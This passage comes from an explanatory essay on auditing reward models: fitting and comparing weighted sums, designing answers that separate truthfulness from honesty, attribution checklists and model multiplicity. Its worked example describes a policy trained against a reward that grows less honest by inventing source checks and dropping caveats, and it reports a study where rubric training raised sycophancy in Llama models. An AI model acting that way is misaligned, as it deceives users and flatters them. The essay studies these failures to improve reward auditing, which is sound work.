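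One of their conclusions about the census data is also too strong. For one woman whose income the forests underestimated, gender had almost no attribution in any forest. They suggest that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models relied on gender. But the forests also used a person's relationship within the household, which distinguishes husbands from wives, so the forests could have responded to gender without using the gender input.

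### An audit of the example reward model

Suppose a developer has 800 rated answers and has deployed model B, which weights truthfulness, honesty and conciseness at 0.5 each. The developer tells an auditor that "this model rewards honesty".

The auditor first identifies this as a claim about the model and confirms it using the weight of 0.5. But the developer wants to know whether the reward is safe to train against, which also depends on the other three claims.

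Next, the auditor computes how the components' score differences between answers to the same prompt correlate with each other. Truthfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.9, and neither is correlated with conciseness. The auditor also checks that the honesty score agrees with independent measurements of honesty on answers matched for truthfulness.

Refitting the weights on resampled ratings gives honesty a weight between 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of cases, so the positive weight is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

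The range over good models is much wider. Among weighted sums within 5% of the best loss, honesty's weight runs from −0.01 to 1.01, so some good models give it no weight. The lower limit is so close to zero that the auditor's finding also depends on the sample. In about 44 of every 100 samples of 800 ratings, the whole range would lie above zero, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that all good models reward honesty. The auditor can check for this by recomputing the range on each resampled dataset, as Donnelly and colleagues do.

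Combining truthfulness and honesty, the two inputs that the data cannot separate, gives a firmer result. Their weights add up to between 0.77 and 1.23 in every good model, so all of these models score an answer higher when it is better on both.

To learn about honesty separately from truthfulness, the auditor needs answers that have only one of the two qualities. For example, an answer might be correct about its subject but include a false claim that its author checked the sources, or it might contain a factual error but be clearly labelled as a guess. Suppose the auditor has raters score 320 answers designed so that truthfulness and honesty have a correlation of −0.5, with the same means and variances as before. The correlation across all 1,120 answers is then 0.5. The table compares this with having raters score another 320 ordinary answers instead.

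| | 800 ordinary | 1,120 ordinary | 800 ordinary and 320 designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of truthfulness and honesty | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Standard error of honesty's weight | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| Honesty's weight among good models | −0.01 to 1.01 | −0.01 to 1.01 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| Loss of model A, which ignores honesty | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

At the same tolerance, the range of weights on honesty narrows from 0.5 ± 0.51 to 0.5 ± 0.26, so every good model now rewards honesty. Additional ordinary ratings would not have narrowed this range. The designed answers also narrow the 95% confidence interval for the raters' own weight on honesty to 0.43–0.57, which strengthens the claim about their preferences.

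The gain comes from a stricter test of what counts as a good model. Model A predicts ratings of ordinary answers almost as well as model B, but it misjudges the designed answers. Training can make unusual answers common, so a developer has only a weak case for judging a reward model on ordinary answers alone.

Designed answers may also fail to differ in the intended way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 prompts that varied the subject, the stakes, the user's openness to disagreement and the tactic used to press for agreement. In a check of 210 prompts, two automated judges both detected the intended tactic in 75.7% but agreed that it was dominant in only 23.3%. The auditor should therefore score the designed answers on every component before paying for ratings.

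How the auditor generates the answers also affects how they differ. Movva and colleagues compared two preference datasets whose annotators had received the same instructions. In PRISM, which sampled answers from 21 LLMs, the answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model refused. In Community Alignment, one LLM wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, which differed more in content. This suggests that asking for specific combinations of truthfulness and honesty will work better than sampling more answers and hoping they vary.

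The auditor then intervenes on the text by having an LLM rewrite answers twice, as in RATE. Suppose that for each point honesty rises, the reward rises by 0.6 and truthfulness rises by 0.2. At a weight of 0.5, truthfulness accounts for 0.1 of the reward increase. That leaves 0.5 for honesty, which matches the fitted weight.

Finally, the developer trains a policy against model B with a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the starting policy. Suppose that in the starting policy's own answers, honesty has a correlation of −0.5 with truthfulness, because the policy supports its best answers with invented checks. Suppose also that honesty has a correlation of −0.7 with conciseness, because shorter answers leave out caveats. The change in average honesty is

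0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (−0.7) = −0.10.

The policy becomes slightly less honest, although model B passed every earlier test. If the developer trains a second policy with honesty's weight set to zero, that policy's honesty falls by 0.60. The weight on honesty therefore raises honesty by 0.5, but the rewards for truthfulness and conciseness outweigh this effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a similar paired comparison on a real policy. For each of several values, such as supportiveness and empathy, they had an LLM write one rubric that emphasised the value and one that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, versions of Llama 3.2 3B trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressing ones. The researchers had picked values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Randomly chosen values had effects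 in both directions, so a value's name alone was a poor guide to its effect on the policy.

The auditor also repeats the earlier calculations on the trained policy's answers. Honesty's weight now ranges from 0.06 to 0.94 among models within 5% of the best, because conciseness has become another partial substitute for honesty.

The auditor may write: "With truthfulness and conciseness held fixed, model B's reward rises by 0.5 for each point of honesty. Every weighted sum whose loss on our 1,120 rated answers is within 5% of the best also gives honesty a positive weight."

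The auditor may not write: "This model rewards honesty, so a chatbot trained against it will become more honest."

### Reporting the result

Readers can check such a sentence only if the auditor publishes the choices behind it. Sarpong and Commey published a checklist for attribution studies in July 2026, which they describe as a proposal, not a ratified standard. Its ten items fall into three blocks:

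- The question: which model and output the study explains, what counts as one input, and what the study compares the output with.
- The method: how it fills in missing inputs, how it samples them, which mathematical properties the attributions have, and how large the approximation error is.
- The evidence: whether the attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised, how faithful and stable they are, and which known failures could apply.

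Their examples show that a report can be short. One covers a credit-risk model in a single paragraph. It discloses that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, and warns that interventional SHAP understates their joint effect. The disclosure is useful, but the warning doesn't hold for every model. In a weighted sum, interventional SHAP gives the correct total for the pair, but it's uncertain how other good models would divide that total. At a correlation of 0.71, honesty's weight in the example would range from 0.18 to 0.82.

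The checklist covers attributions for one fitted model, so it is mainly useful for claims about that model. For a reward model, the auditor would also have to report the kind of claim, the correlations of the score differences, the tolerance and the resulting range, the evidence for each component's label, and any policies trained.

A 2026 protocol deals with components that nobody named in advance. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied reward models with several heads whose weights depend on the prompt. ArmoRM has a similar design, but its developers trained each head on a named objective, whereas these heads learn only from overall preferences. The protocol has three tests:

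- Coherence: do the prompts that give a head the most weight have something in common that a person can describe?
- Correspondence: is the head more accurate than the others on those prompts, and does raising its weight change preferences as the description predicts?
- Composability: can developers combine the heads in new proportions to match preferences that the model was not trained on?

With ordinary training, the heads largely failed to specialize by subject. On Reddit questions from four subject areas, 60.8% of the prompts that gave a head the most weight came from its main subject, and the heads had no advantage on their main subjects. The researchers then added penalties that made the model rely on few heads at a time and made the heads' scores less correlated. The share rose to 84.8%, and each head beat the average head on its own subject by 5.6 percentage points, but overall accuracy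 fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

The heads also became easier to recombine. Reweighting them using 50 examples of a new preference, such as one for humour, raised accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for heads trained in the ordinary way. In a small test, a policy trained on a reward adapted for creativity was compared with one trained on the original reward, and its answers won 53.0% of comparisons and lost 45.5%.

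As a control in the test of correspondence, the researchers also raised the weights of randomly chosen heads. This changed many preferences too, but they got more of the intended changes when they chose the head whose most strongly weighted prompts most often involved the desired attribute. An auditor who changes an honesty feature should likewise compare the result with the results of changing unrelated features.

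Passing all three tests would not show that a head rewards honesty, because the descriptions cover the prompts on which a head is active, such as competition mathematics, not the qualities it rewards in an answer. The heads also depend on the developer's choice of penalties. On a larger dataset, models trained with and without the penalties had accuracies of 83.8% and 84.8% but very different heads. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the heads show how people's preferences divide up.

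### Is this standard too strict?

Few teams are likely to do all this for every claim, but the steps vary widely in effort. When the final reward is a weighted sum, computing the correlations, refits and ranges takes seconds once the component scores exist. Designed answers require writers and raters, and training policies takes far more resources, especially with several runs from different starting points.

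Neural networks are harder to audit in this way. Laberge and colleagues handle additive models, kernel regression and random forests, but they warn that the Rashomon set of a neural network may be too large to estimate realistically. They suggest training a few networks that differ as much as possible, though they leave how to do this to future work.

They also discuss the objection that requiring all good models to agree is too strict. If 999 of 1,000 good models rank truthfulness above conciseness and one does not, their method leaves the two unranked. They reply that the remaining model fits well enough to count as good, and that a developer who thinks it fits too poorly should lower the tolerance.

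Their other reason is that majority rankings can be inconsistent. Suppose one model ranks the inputs T-H-C, another H-C-T, and a third C-T-H. Two of the three models put T above H, two put H above C, and two put C above T, so the majority ranking is circular.

This is a good reason not to build a full ranking from majorities. It matters less for a single claim such as "95% of the good models we trained reward honesty", which is informative if the auditor explains how they sampled the models. Such a claim can help a developer decide what to investigate next, but the deployed model could be among the other 5%.

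Another version of the objection is that differences between good models may hardly matter in practice. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. They used records of about 17,500 releases to train many similarly accurate models with different weights. The models agreed about individual inmates much more often than in the theoretical worst case. Where they disagreed, Singh and Castillo propose giving the inmate the lowest risk that any model assigns.

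That is reassuring for a tool that assesses people much like those in its data, but less so for a reward model, because a policy can learn to write the kinds of answers to which good models give different scores.

Refuting a claim also takes much less work than establishing it. In the example, the auditor can refute the claim that every model within 5% of the best loss rewards honesty by refitting once to the ordinary ratings without the honesty score. The auditor can then decide whether designed answers are worth the effort.
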